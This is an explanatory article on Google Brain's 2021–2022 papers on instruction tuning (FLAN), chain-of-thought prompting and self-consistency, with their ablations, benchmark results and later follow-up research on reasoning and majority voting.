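# Instruction tuning, chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency: Google Brain's work of 2021–2022

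## Language models in 2021, and FLAN's test of instruction tuning

Instruction tuning, chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency are three methods for getting better answers from an existing language model. Researchers at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research teams, published them between September 2021 and March 2022. Instruction tuning trains the model further on many tasks phrased as instructions. Chain-of-thought prompting changes the text a user supplies so that the model writes out reasoning steps before its answer. Self-consistency has the model work through the same question many times and returns the most frequent answer.

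A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in a text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network predicts tokens throughout an enormous body of general text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the correct token more probable. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known model of the period, had 175 billion (175B).

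A pretrained language model only continues the text a user gives it, which is called a prompt. In 2021, a person who wanted a translation therefore had to write a prompt whose most likely continuation was the translation. Putting a few solved examples, or exemplars, before the real question helped. Researchers call this few-shot use, and they call a test with no exemplars zero-shot. The older method was fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the pretrained model further on labelled examples of one task. Bosma and Wei (2021) pointed out in *Introducing FLAN* that this takes a large number of examples.

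At each step in generating text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always produces the same output. Sampling picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, so the output varies from run to run.

The three papers came from overlapping groups. Wei, Bosma and colleagues posted the first version of *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* on 3 September 2021. The paper introduced instruction tuning and a model named FLAN. Wei, Wang and colleagues followed with *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* in January 2022, and *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* appeared in March. Jason Wei and Quoc Le worked on all three. Maarten Bosma, who had the original idea for FLAN, also worked on the second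 paper, while Xuezhi Wang, Dale Schuurmans, Ed Chi and Denny Zhou worked on the second and third.

### How FLAN turned datasets into instructions

GPT-3 did far worse zero-shot than few-shot on reading comprehension, question answering and several other kinds of task, but most users would rather type a request than assemble examples. To address this, Wei and colleagues used FLAN to test whether training a model on many tasks phrased as instructions would make it better at kinds of task it had not been trained on.

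Writing a large set of instructions and answers from scratch would have been expensive, so they converted 62 public datasets into this form and sorted them into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation, summarization and sentiment analysis. One cluster was natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each record there holds a premise ("At my age you will probably have learnt one lesson"), a hypothesis ("It's not certain how many lessons you'll learn by your thirties") and a label giving the correct answer. A FLAN template marks the two sentences as premise and hypothesis and then gives the question, "Does the premise entail the hypothesis?" The GPT-3 prompt for the same record was designed to resemble text from pretraining, and ends in "true, false, or neither? answer:".

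The team wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset. Up to three reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a given review was positive. For classification tasks, they also appended a list of the permitted answers. Without the list, a model might spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes", so comparing the probabilities of the exact words "yes" and "no" would be misleading.

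The training itself is ordinary next-token prediction, scored on the answer. In the general form that *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes, with an instruction I and a completion C made up of tokens C₁ to Cₙ, training minimises

L = −Σₜ log p(Cₜ | I, C₁, …, Cₜ₋₁)

so the loss falls as the model gives the reference answer a higher probability, given the instruction.

FLAN started from LaMDA-PT, a Google model of 137B parameters pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, code, dialogue and Wikipedia. Tuning ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or roughly 246 million tokens, about one ten-thousandth of the pretraining text. It took about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's own chips.

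FLAN was several models. Earlier studies had often counted a dataset as unseen if that particular dataset was missing from training, even if the model had trained on other datasets for the same task. Wei and colleagues instead withheld the whole cluster of similar datasets, so they had to tune a separate copy of LaMDA-PT for each cluster they wanted to test. When they tested inference, they also withheld the paraphrase datasets because the two clusters were similar. They acknowledged that drawing the clusters was somewhat subjective, but the test was strict by the standards of the time and of much of the work that followed.

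### The results, and which comparison to trust

Zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. This count uses, for each dataset, the template that scored best on development data, a set of labelled examples kept aside for such choices. (The first version of the paper reported 19. The twentieth came from rerunning the trivia dataset TriviaQA on the same questions that GPT-3 had faced.) The choice of template can make a large difference. On CB, a tiny inference dataset with 56 test examples, the best template scored 83.9% and the average template 64.1%. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, did not choose prompts this way for their own model, arguing that it leaks information from the test into a supposedly zero-shot result. They also suspected that GPT-3's published scores came from hand-tuned prompts, in which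 case the count compares the two models using the best prompts for each. Even so, it overstates the results that someone typing a single instruction would have got.

A bigger problem is that FLAN and GPT-3 differ in much more than instruction tuning. LaMDA-PT was smaller than GPT-3 but was trained on about five times as much text. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, FLAN beat GPT-3 by a wide margin. But untuned LaMDA-PT already scored 81.0% and FLAN averaged 80.2%, so instruction tuning did not produce that win.

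The cleaner comparison is therefore between FLAN and its base model, LaMDA-PT, which has the same architecture, size and pretraining. But LaMDA-PT scored near zero on most text-generation tasks when given FLAN's instructions. Asked to translate "The dog runs" into French, for example, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". Wei and colleagues instead tested it with GPT-3's prompts, which nobody had adjusted for LaMDA-PT, so its scores may somewhat understate its ability.

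Instruction tuning raised the base model's scores on most datasets, often by a lot. It did little for commonsense and coreference tasks in which the model picks the best ending for a sentence or passage, and FLAN beat the base model on only three of these seven tasks. Some of the losses were slight. FLAN scored 56.4% against the base model's 57.0% on HellaSwag, and 67.3% against 68.3% on Winogrande. Wei and colleagues explained that pretraining already trains the model to finish passages, so an instruction adds nothing. That fits the pattern well, and it suggests that much of FLAN's gain elsewhere came from getting the model to treat an instruction as a request rather than as text to continue.

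### Taking the method apart

The team ran three ablations, experiments that remove or vary one ingredient at a time, to test what the gains depended on. In the first, they held out inference, commonsense reasoning and question answering from memory, then tuned on one to seven of the remaining clusters. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and had not levelled off at seven. Using four datasets per cluster instead of one improved performance by almost 10% on average, whereas using ten differently worded instruction templates instead of one made hardly any difference.

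Another ablation removed the instructions, since the gains might have come from practising many tasks at once, however they were phrased. FLAN averaged 55.2 over four held-out clusters. A model tuned on bare inputs and outputs averaged 37.3, but that figure is hard to read, because the test still used instructions that this model had never met in tuning. A fairer control put the name of the task and dataset in front of each input, in testing as well as in tuning. It averaged 47.0. The gap of about eight points is the better estimate of what natural-language instructions contributed. (On inference alone, the named version actually beat FLAN, 60.2 to 56.2, largely thanks to those 56 examples in CB.)

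The remaining ablation varied model size and gave the paper's most surprising result. Instruction tuning improved performance on held-out tasks at 68B and 137B parameters but worsened it at 422M, 2B and 8B. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning some 40 tasks might use up a small model's capacity, leaving none for the general skill of following instructions. Taken at face value, the result put instruction tuning among the abilities that appear only in large models, a category that researchers later disputed.

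### Small models after FLAN

It did not hold as a general rule. Within weeks, Sanh and colleagues had tuned a model called T0 in much the same way, also on datasets from a pool of 62, and found clear gains on held-out tasks at both 3B and 11B parameters. The 11B model matched or beat every size of GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets.

They proposed two reasons for the conflict. First, T0 was built on T5, an encoder-decoder model, in which one part of the network reads the input and another writes the output. T5's pretraining had mostly consisted of filling in blanked-out text, while LaMDA-PT had only been trained to predict text from left to right. Second, T0's prompts were more varied, because 36 contributors from 24 institutions had written them and the organisers encouraged unusual phrasing. One prompt is written as if by an administrator of the website Quora who wants to know whether two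 posts are the same question and can be merged. More prompts per dataset did help T0, but they had barely helped FLAN. Since the two projects differed in both model and prompts, comparing them didn't properly test either explanation.

In Google's follow-up, Hyung Won Chung and colleagues applied an enlarged instruction-tuning recipe to PaLM, a left-to-right model like LaMDA-PT, and to T5, producing Flan-PaLM and Flan-T5. Wei and Tay (2022) report in *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* that the recipe covered more than 1,800 tasks and mixed prompts with and without exemplars. For the largest PaLM, at 540B parameters, tuning used 0.2% of the pretraining compute. Across PaLM models from 8B parameters up, performance on unseen tasks improved with the number of tuning tasks. An 8B left-to-right model can therefore benefit from instruction tuning, so T5's architecture cannot be the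 only reason smaller models do.

The capacity explanation looks weaker too. If 40 tasks use up a small network's capacity, 1,800 should do more damage. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, tuned five sizes of T5 on between 8 tasks and the full set. Scores on exam questions outside the tuning data kept rising with the number of tasks for every size but the smallest, whose performance peaked earlier. Perhaps capacity does limit very small networks. But "held out" had become a looser term by then. These exams counted as unseen although the tuning data contained plenty of other question answering, an overlap that FLAN's rule of holding out whole clusters was designed to prevent.

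Wei and Tay report that Flan-U-PaLM improved on PaLM by 10% across a suite of hard benchmarks. Flan-U-PaLM also had a short extra round of pretraining with a different objective, and it outperformed Flan-PaLM, which lacked that extra step, so instruction tuning alone must account for somewhat less than 10%. The Decoder's *Fine-tuning with instructions* reports a big jump from no tuning to 282 tasks and only a small one from there to 1,836, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the first 282 tasks.

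Chung and colleagues also added examples with written-out reasoning to the training mix. Longpre and colleagues tested the effect of these examples by training a 3B Flan-T5 without them. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, the model was prompted to reason in steps. Its zero-shot score fell from 33.9 to 18.2 and its few-shot score from 35.2 to 12.0. On MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, the zero-shot score fell by less than three points.

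### Instructions and human preferences

People often mention FLAN together with InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in March 2022, but the two solve different problems. FLAN's training data came from research datasets in which each input has a reference answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, began with requests that customers had typed into OpenAI's interface, along with some that hired labelers wrote. The labelers wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with these answers. The labelers then ranked competing outputs, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-3 to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

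Ouyang and colleagues also ran a direct comparison, tuning the 175B GPT-3 on FLAN's data. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's output 78% of the time. Reinforcement learning explains only part of this, because the FLAN version also lost to the model trained on written demonstrations alone. The main problem was the mix of tasks in FLAN's data. Classification and question answering dominate research datasets because they are easy to score automatically, but they made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. InstructGPT also had an advantage because the test prompts came from the same source as its training data. On some academic benchmarks, training on preferences lowered GPT-3's scores, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues reduced but did not eliminate.

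### New abilities, or old ones brought out?

Bosma and Wei presented FLAN as a way to "unlock" knowledge that a model already had. The scores Wei and colleagues published allow a rough check of this claim. If the untuned model does as well as the tuned one once a few exemplars show it the task, then tuning has mainly brought out an existing ability.

| Test | Base model, zero-shot | Base model, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot |
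|---|---|---|---|
| French to English translation (BLEU, overlap with a human translation) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions (%) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| SST-2, sentiment of film reviews (%) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| ANLI round 1, inference (%) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |
| ANLI round 2, inference (%) | 39.9 | 37.5 | 43.9 |

The first three rows are strong evidence that instruction tuning, like the exemplars, drew out abilities the network already had. Five sentence pairs are too few to teach it French, so it must have learned the language earlier. Ouyang and colleagues saw something similar with GPT-3, which could answer questions about computer code but needed more careful prompting than InstructGPT.

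Many later papers suggest the same thing. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* describes the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that models acquire nearly all their capabilities in pretraining and that a small, good tuning set is enough, and contrasts this with the prevailing preference for very large ones. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) summarises two studies from 2024. Lin and colleagues compared models' token probabilities before and after tuning and found that most of the shifts fell on stylistic tokens such as connecting words. Ren and colleagues concluded that tuning lines instructions up with knowledge already in the parameters. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) goes further, arguing that instruction data cannot exceed its source material. For example, a question about revenue growth written from a financial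 report only makes explicit a comparison that the report's table already offered. This claim is argued rather than measured, and it fits poorly with a now common practice, described in *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (2025), in which a teacher model writes the answers that a student learns from. The source material is then another model, which may well have abilities that the student lacks.

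The ANLI results are harder to explain this way. Exemplars did not improve the base model's scores there, yet FLAN gained four to eight points even though its tuning excluded every inference and paraphrase dataset. Tuning also changes how models process text. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) compared how base and instruction-tuned models handle repeated items and found that tuning shifts the default from automatic to controlled processing. It cites a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that tuning changes which relationships in a text the network's attention mechanism picks up. But a change in processing does not establish that the model gained a new ability, and the base model may already have had an ability that a few exemplars failed to reveal.

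Wei and colleagues also tried a more forceful way of changing the input, called prompt tuning. An optimiser adjusts a short string of numbers placed in front of the input, here the length of ten tokens, and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. On CB, the base model scored 42.9% zero-shot. With a string optimised on the full training set, it scored 87.5%, well above FLAN's zero-shot average of 64.1%. CB is very small, and the string was optimised on labelled examples of the task, whereas FLAN was trained without any. But the improvement over the base model came from changing only the input.

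## Chain-of-thought prompting: showing the steps before the answer

Chain-of-thought prompting also changes only the input, but it does so in ordinary language, with exemplars that show the working as well as the answer. Researchers had known for several years that written steps could help a model with arithmetic, but until late 2021 they mostly trained models to write such steps.

Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a written explanation of the solution. They trained a network to produce the explanation before choosing an answer, using small programs that did the arithmetic. It answered 36.4% correctly. Standard networks that wrote explanations without such programs scored about 20%, no better than guessing among the five options.

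OpenAI's Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, the dataset used for most of the results in this section. People wrote its 8,500 grade-school problems and solved them in plain sentences. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. A 6B version of GPT-3 solved 20.6% after fine-tuning on the written solutions, but only 5.2% after fine-tuning on the bare answers. Extrapolating from their results, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a fine-tuned model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, over 50,000 times as many as GPT-3, to reach 80%. They therefore trained a second network, a verifier, to judge whether a solution was correct. For each problem they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier ranked highest. With the 175B GPT-3, this method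 solved 55% of the problems.

The closest precursor, *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021), also came from Google, and Maarten Bosma worked on it too. It addressed a limitation of the transformer, the kind of network behind all these models. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so if it must answer at once, it has the same amount of computation for a hard sum as for an easy one. Nye and colleagues gave it a "scratchpad", text for intermediate results. Most of their experiments used fine-tuning, but in one they put four worked polynomial problems in the prompt of a 137B model, and accuracy on new polynomials rose from 8.8% to 20.1%. Getting a model to show its steps by prompting alone was therefore not wholly new in 2022.

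### Eight worked examples

Wei and colleagues made the approach more general. They wrote the steps in everyday English instead of a fixed notation, trained no models, and tried the method on arithmetic, commonsense questions and symbol puzzles.

The best-known exemplar is about Roger, who has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. In standard prompting, the exemplar gives only the answer, 11. In chain-of-thought prompting, the steps come first: Roger started with 5 balls, two cans of three make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The prompt ends with a new question about how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. After the standard exemplar, the model answered 27. After the exemplar with steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

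Wei and colleagues wrote eight exemplars of this kind by hand, without trying out different wordings, and used the same eight for four of their five sets of maths problems. For the fifth, the multiple-choice algebra dataset of 2017, they took four exemplars from its training data. They used greedy decoding throughout. The percentages of correct answers on GSM8K were as follows.

| Model | Standard prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting |
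|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 8B | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA 68B | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 175B | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 |

PaLM's 56.9% beat the 55% of GPT-3 with a verifier. OpenAI's system could use a calculator, so *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought* (Wei and Zhou, 2022) also gives PaLM's score with one, 58%. This is remarkable because PaLM's prompt had only eight examples, while OpenAI's system was trained on 7,500. But PaLM had three times as many parameters as GPT-3, so the result does not show that prompting beats a verifier when the models are the same size. On the old algebra dataset, PaLM scored 35.8%, slightly less than the small trained network in 2017.

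The 175B model in the GPT-3 row was text-davinci-002, which Wei and colleagues presumed to be an InstructGPT model. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) reports that on the original GPT-3, worked exemplars brought little improvement over standard ones. Instruction tuning, or something else that OpenAI changed between the versions, seems to have made the method far more effective on GPT-3. The method doesn't always require instruction tuning, because PaLM gained 39 points without it.

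### How large a model has to be

Wei and colleagues concluded that the method improves performance only in models of about 100B parameters. This claim dates from the first version of the paper and fits that version's results, which came mostly from LaMDA, reasonably well, but it doesn't fit the PaLM results they added later. Chain of thought tripled the 62B PaLM's score on GSM8K and raised its score on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step problems, from 7.3% to 73.7%. Even the 8B model rose from 4.2% to 15.8% on MultiArith. An appendix to the final version describes the pattern more accurately, stating that chain of thought hurts most models smaller than 10B.

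Small models wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and often repeated themselves or never reached an answer. Somewhat larger models made more recognisable mistakes. When asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from 4 feet of wire, PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while PaLM 540B converted the length to 48 inches and correctly answered 8. Wei and colleagues classified 45 errors by the 62B model: 20 were misunderstandings of this sort and 18 were missing steps. PaLM 540B fixed a substantial share of both.

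Chain-of-thought prompting now helps models far smaller than 100B parameters, so that threshold reflected how companies trained models in 2022 more than size itself. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) tested three instruction-tuned models of 7B, 8B and 32B parameters and found that writing out steps added 54 to 68 points on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder problems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the falling size requirement to better methods and to fine-tuning on chains of thought. It notes that developers can also transfer reasoning to a far smaller model by distillation, which means training it on a large model's output.

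### Losses, and the luck of the prompt

The method did not always help, even in the largest models. On CSQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions, chain of thought lowered GPT-3's score from 79.5% to 73.5% and raised PaLM's by less than two points. GPT-3 also lost about two points on problems that need only one operation, where it already scored above 90%. Wei and colleagues advised using chain of thought where a task is hard, takes several steps, and barely improves with model size under standard prompting. One such task is joining the last letters of two words, on which PaLM 540B scored 7.6% with standard exemplars and about 99% with exemplars that showed the steps. It also scored 63% on four-word names, which were longer than any in the exemplars.

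Results also varied with who wrote the steps. Three of the researchers independently wrote chains of thought for the same exemplars, and the team tested them on LaMDA 137B. In one task, the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after several people had each either flipped it or left it alone. The first writer's prompt scored 99.6%, the second's 77.5% and the third's 71.4%, against 49.0% for standard prompting. On GSM8K the order was reversed, from 17.6% for the third writer's prompt to 14.3% for the first's. All three prompts beat standard prompting on both tasks, which supports the claim that the method does not depend on one person's style, but the size of the gain does depend on the wording. In an early trial, two of the researchers could not write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, while another wrote one that solved the task perfectly.

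### What the controls ruled out

On GSM8K, LaMDA 137B scored 6.5% with standard prompting and 14.3% with chain-of-thought prompting. A worked exemplar differs from a standard one in several ways, so Wei and colleagues tested some simpler explanations for the gain.

Exemplars that gave only an equation before the answer did not help on these problems, and the model scored 5.4% with them. One question asks for the total points of a ping-pong player who scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. With equation-only exemplars, the model mixed up minutes and points, writing (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. With exemplars that explained the steps in full sentences, it worked out 5 points for the second period and 9 in total. On easier datasets, where the equation can be read directly from the question, equation-only exemplars brought much of the benefit.

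Another possibility was that extra tokens help simply because the network does some computation for each one. To test this, the team had the model write a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation. It scored 6.4%, the same as standard prompting within the margin of error. The extra tokens alone therefore gave LaMDA no measurable benefit, though it had not been trained to use the dots.

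The last and most convincing of the three controls showed that the gain depends on the model writing the steps first and then using them. When the exemplars put the reasoning after the answer, the score was 6.1%. A language model writes from left to right, so steps that come after the answer cannot affect it. If the exemplars had helped only by reminding the model of relevant knowledge, the position of the steps should not have mattered.

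These results concern a gain of under eight points in a weak model. The gain for PaLM 540B was five times as large, and its results followed much the same pattern.

### Why the steps help

The controls showed that the model's own steps matter. Wang and colleagues tested whether the steps in the exemplars have to be right by rewriting them so that the reasoning no longer made sense. In one exemplar, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The proper solution adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35, leaving 39. The rewritten solution subtracts 32 from 42, adds 35, and then subtracts an unexplained 6, also leaving 39.

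On 800 GSM8K questions, text-davinci-002 scored 15.4% with standard exemplars, 48.5% with correct steps and 39.5% with these invalid ones. Wang and colleagues describe this as keeping more than 80% of the performance. The invalid steps kept about 73% of the gain over standard exemplars, which is still surprisingly high. When the model reached a correct answer, its own steps were nearly always sound, even though every exemplar it saw contained invalid reasoning. The relevance and order of the steps mattered much more than their validity. The model scored 23.1% with jumbled steps and 11.0% with steps unrelated to the question, which was worse than with no steps.

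So the exemplars can hardly have taught the model arithmetic. They mainly showed it what form an answer should take, and its ability to fill in that form came from earlier training. The few-shot comparisons suggested the same about FLAN. This doesn't explain why the form is so useful, but there is a proposed theoretical explanation.

In a transformer with L layers, information can pass through at most L layers before an immediate answer. If the model first writes T tokens, each becomes input for the next, so information can pass through up to about L × (T + 1) layers. A longer chain therefore allows a longer sequential calculation. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) summarises proofs by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that transformers without intermediate tokens can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which contains problems that a circuit of fixed depth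 can solve however long the input is. Computer scientists believe that working out where five cups end up after a long series of swaps lies outside this class. With a long enough chain of thought, a transformer can solve such problems.

Dots do not have this effect. A dot is the same whatever the network computed before it, so it carries no result forward to be processed again. Adding dots makes the computation wider but no deeper, and a transformer with any reasonable number of them stays within TC⁰. But many problems within TC⁰ may still be too hard to answer immediately, and Pfau and colleagues found one where dots helped. They trained a small transformer of 34M parameters to say whether any three entries in a list add up to zero (counting only the last digit of each sum). It learned to do this perfectly with dots before the answer, but failed without them even after five times as much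 training.

The network learned to use the dots only when its training data included worked solutions whose steps it could compute independently and all at once. Ordinary chains of thought, in which each step builds on the last, did not work. Pfau and colleagues thought it unlikely that the language models of the time could use dots, and earlier tests on Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had found no benefit. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports some benefit for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3. On two-step questions about the position of a letter, dots or counting raised its accuracy from 61% to 70%. On adding two facts, 50 dots raised it only from 21.1% to 24.1%. The 2022 control result therefore holds for LaMDA but not for every model.

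The proofs concern problems that grow without limit. A GSM8K problem has at most eight steps, and a network with dozens of layers might in principle solve it without written steps. So the proofs show that written steps can extend what a transformer can compute, but not that this is why they helped on GSM8K. Written steps may also help because pretraining text is full of solutions that proceed in small steps, each of which is easy to predict.

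### Five words instead of eight examples

If exemplars mainly set the form, a plain request might have the same effect. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the exemplars and began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step." After the model wrote its reasoning, they prompted it again for the final answer. With the phrase, text-davinci-002 solved 78.7% of MultiArith problems, up from 17.7%, and its GSM8K score rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight exemplars with worked steps did better, at 93.0% and 48.7%, but eight standard exemplars, which gave only the answers, did far worse, at 33.8% and 15.6%.

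Kojima and colleagues compared sixteen phrasings on MultiArith. Starting the answer with "First," scored 77.3%, and "Let's think" scored 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, both close to the result with no phrase. Because they ranked the phrasings on test questions, the top phrasing's score probably slightly overstates how well it works.

Some of the other gains depended on the wording of the prompt used to get the final answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the phrase appeared to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. But the model scored 54.3% without any reasoning when given a different answer prompt, so the improvement came from fixing a bad baseline. On CSQA, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6% with the phrase. Asked where one would find a well-used toy car, the model reasoned that it would be in a child's room,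 which is in a house, and answered "house" instead of the expected "child's room".

This weakness outside mathematics turned out to be general. For *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched the papers of three conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. On average, chain of thought added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without. Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On the broad exam MMLU, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where either the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

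Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution from carrying it out, and found that writing out the steps helped mostly with carrying it out. When a problem could be stated formally, having the model write the plan and a conventional program do the calculation worked better still. Their comparison is a fair description of the models of 2024, but it is weaker evidence about long, open-ended work, because most of the questions outside mathematics were multiple-choice or had short answers.

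### From prompting to training

By then, developers had put so many worked solutions into training that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 wrote out steps by default when given a reasoning problem. To measure direct answering, researchers had to tell the model to answer immediately. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. Developers train such models, mainly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. The training rewards chains that end in correct answers, so the model is no longer limited to the style of eight handwritten examples in a prompt.

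A user who asks a reasoning model to think step by step is therefore asking for something it already does. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which Meincke and colleagues found that such requests had minimal benefit in these models and suggested that simple, direct prompts may be better.

Worked exemplars can even do harm. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three small models from 2024 on GSM8K. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent and, for exemplars from the dataset, shows the best result.

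| Model | Question only | "Let's think step by step" | Worked exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

Mathstral, a model tuned for mathematics, scored almost ten points lower when its prompt included other people's solutions. Pushkin and colleagues think that exemplars distract such a model by making it adapt to an unfamiliar style and format. Its score recovered to 85.5% when they used solutions that Mathstral had written itself, which supports this explanation. Llama, a general-purpose model that sometimes answered before working through the problem, still gained about 13 points from exemplars, and slightly more from the five-word phrase.

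A model can therefore benefit greatly from writing out steps but gain little from a prompt that asks for them. In Kurtulush's results, written steps raise Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score by more than 50 points, but the phrase that asks for them adds only 2.3 points because the model writes them anyway. Many developers still report GSM8K scores with worked exemplars in the prompt, which understates what a model like Mathstral can do.

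## Self-consistency: sampling many solutions and taking a vote

Wei and colleagues used greedy decoding to generate one chain of thought per question, so a single bad step could make the answer wrong. Two months later, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* kept their prompts and changed only how the final answer is chosen.

The user prompts the model with the same worked examples, but samples 40 outputs instead of generating one by greedy decoding. A short program extracts the final answer from each output and returns the most common one. Extraction is easy because the examples lead the model to finish with "The answer is" followed by its answer. The team set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to 0.7 for PaLM and 0.5 for LaMDA, and limited both models to the 40 most probable tokens at each step.

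One test question asks how far Henry travels between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, if the first stop is after 20 miles and the second is 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, PaLM 540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40, leaving out the last 15 miles. One sampled solution calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gave 25. The method relies on correct solutions reaching the same answer even when their steps differ, and on mistaken solutions tending to produce different answers.

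If the m outputs end in answers a₁ to aₘ, self-consistency returns

â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if output i ends in the answer a, and 0 otherwise. This simple count estimates something that nobody could calculate directly. The probability that the model arrives at answer a is a sum over every reasoning path r that leads there:

P(a | question) = Σᵣ P(r, a | question)

There are far too many paths to list, but sampling produces each path in proportion to its probability, so the share of outputs ending in the answer *a* approximates the whole sum. Greedy decoding follows only one path, and even a very probable path may lead to an answer that is less probable overall than another.

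### When a vote succeeds and when it fails

The correct answer wins the vote if it is more common than any single wrong answer, even without a majority. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. Among 40 samples, the correct answer gets about 16 votes and each wrong answer about four, so the vote is right about 99% of the time. More samples bring it closer to certainty.

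Now suppose 40% of samples are right but 50% give the same wrong answer. A vote over 40 samples is right only about a quarter of the time, and a vote over 400 about 2% of the time. The model is as accurate as before on a single try, but voting now lowers its accuracy.

Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, give a similar example with 20 stored answers, eight of them correct, from which nine are drawn at random to vote. The vote is right 97.8% of the time if the twelve wrong answers all differ, and 20.5% if they are all the same. Knowing how often a model is right is therefore not enough to predict how well voting will work.

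*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error of a majority vote on questions with two possible answers. If each sample is right with probability ½ + γ, a vote over m samples is wrong with probability at most e^(−2mγ²), but if each is right with probability ½ − γ, the vote is wrong with probability at least 1 − e^(−2mγ²). Extra samples therefore reduce random error but cannot correct a model whose most probable answer is wrong.

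### The gains in 2022

On GSM8K, the most common answer was usually a good choice. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, with the voting scores averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Vote over 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| LaMDA 137B | 17.1 | 27.7 |
| PaLM 540B | 56.5 | 74.4 |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-001 | 14.6 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-002 | 60.1 | 78.0 |

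(The greedy scores for LaMDA and PaLM differ slightly from those that Wei and colleagues reported.)

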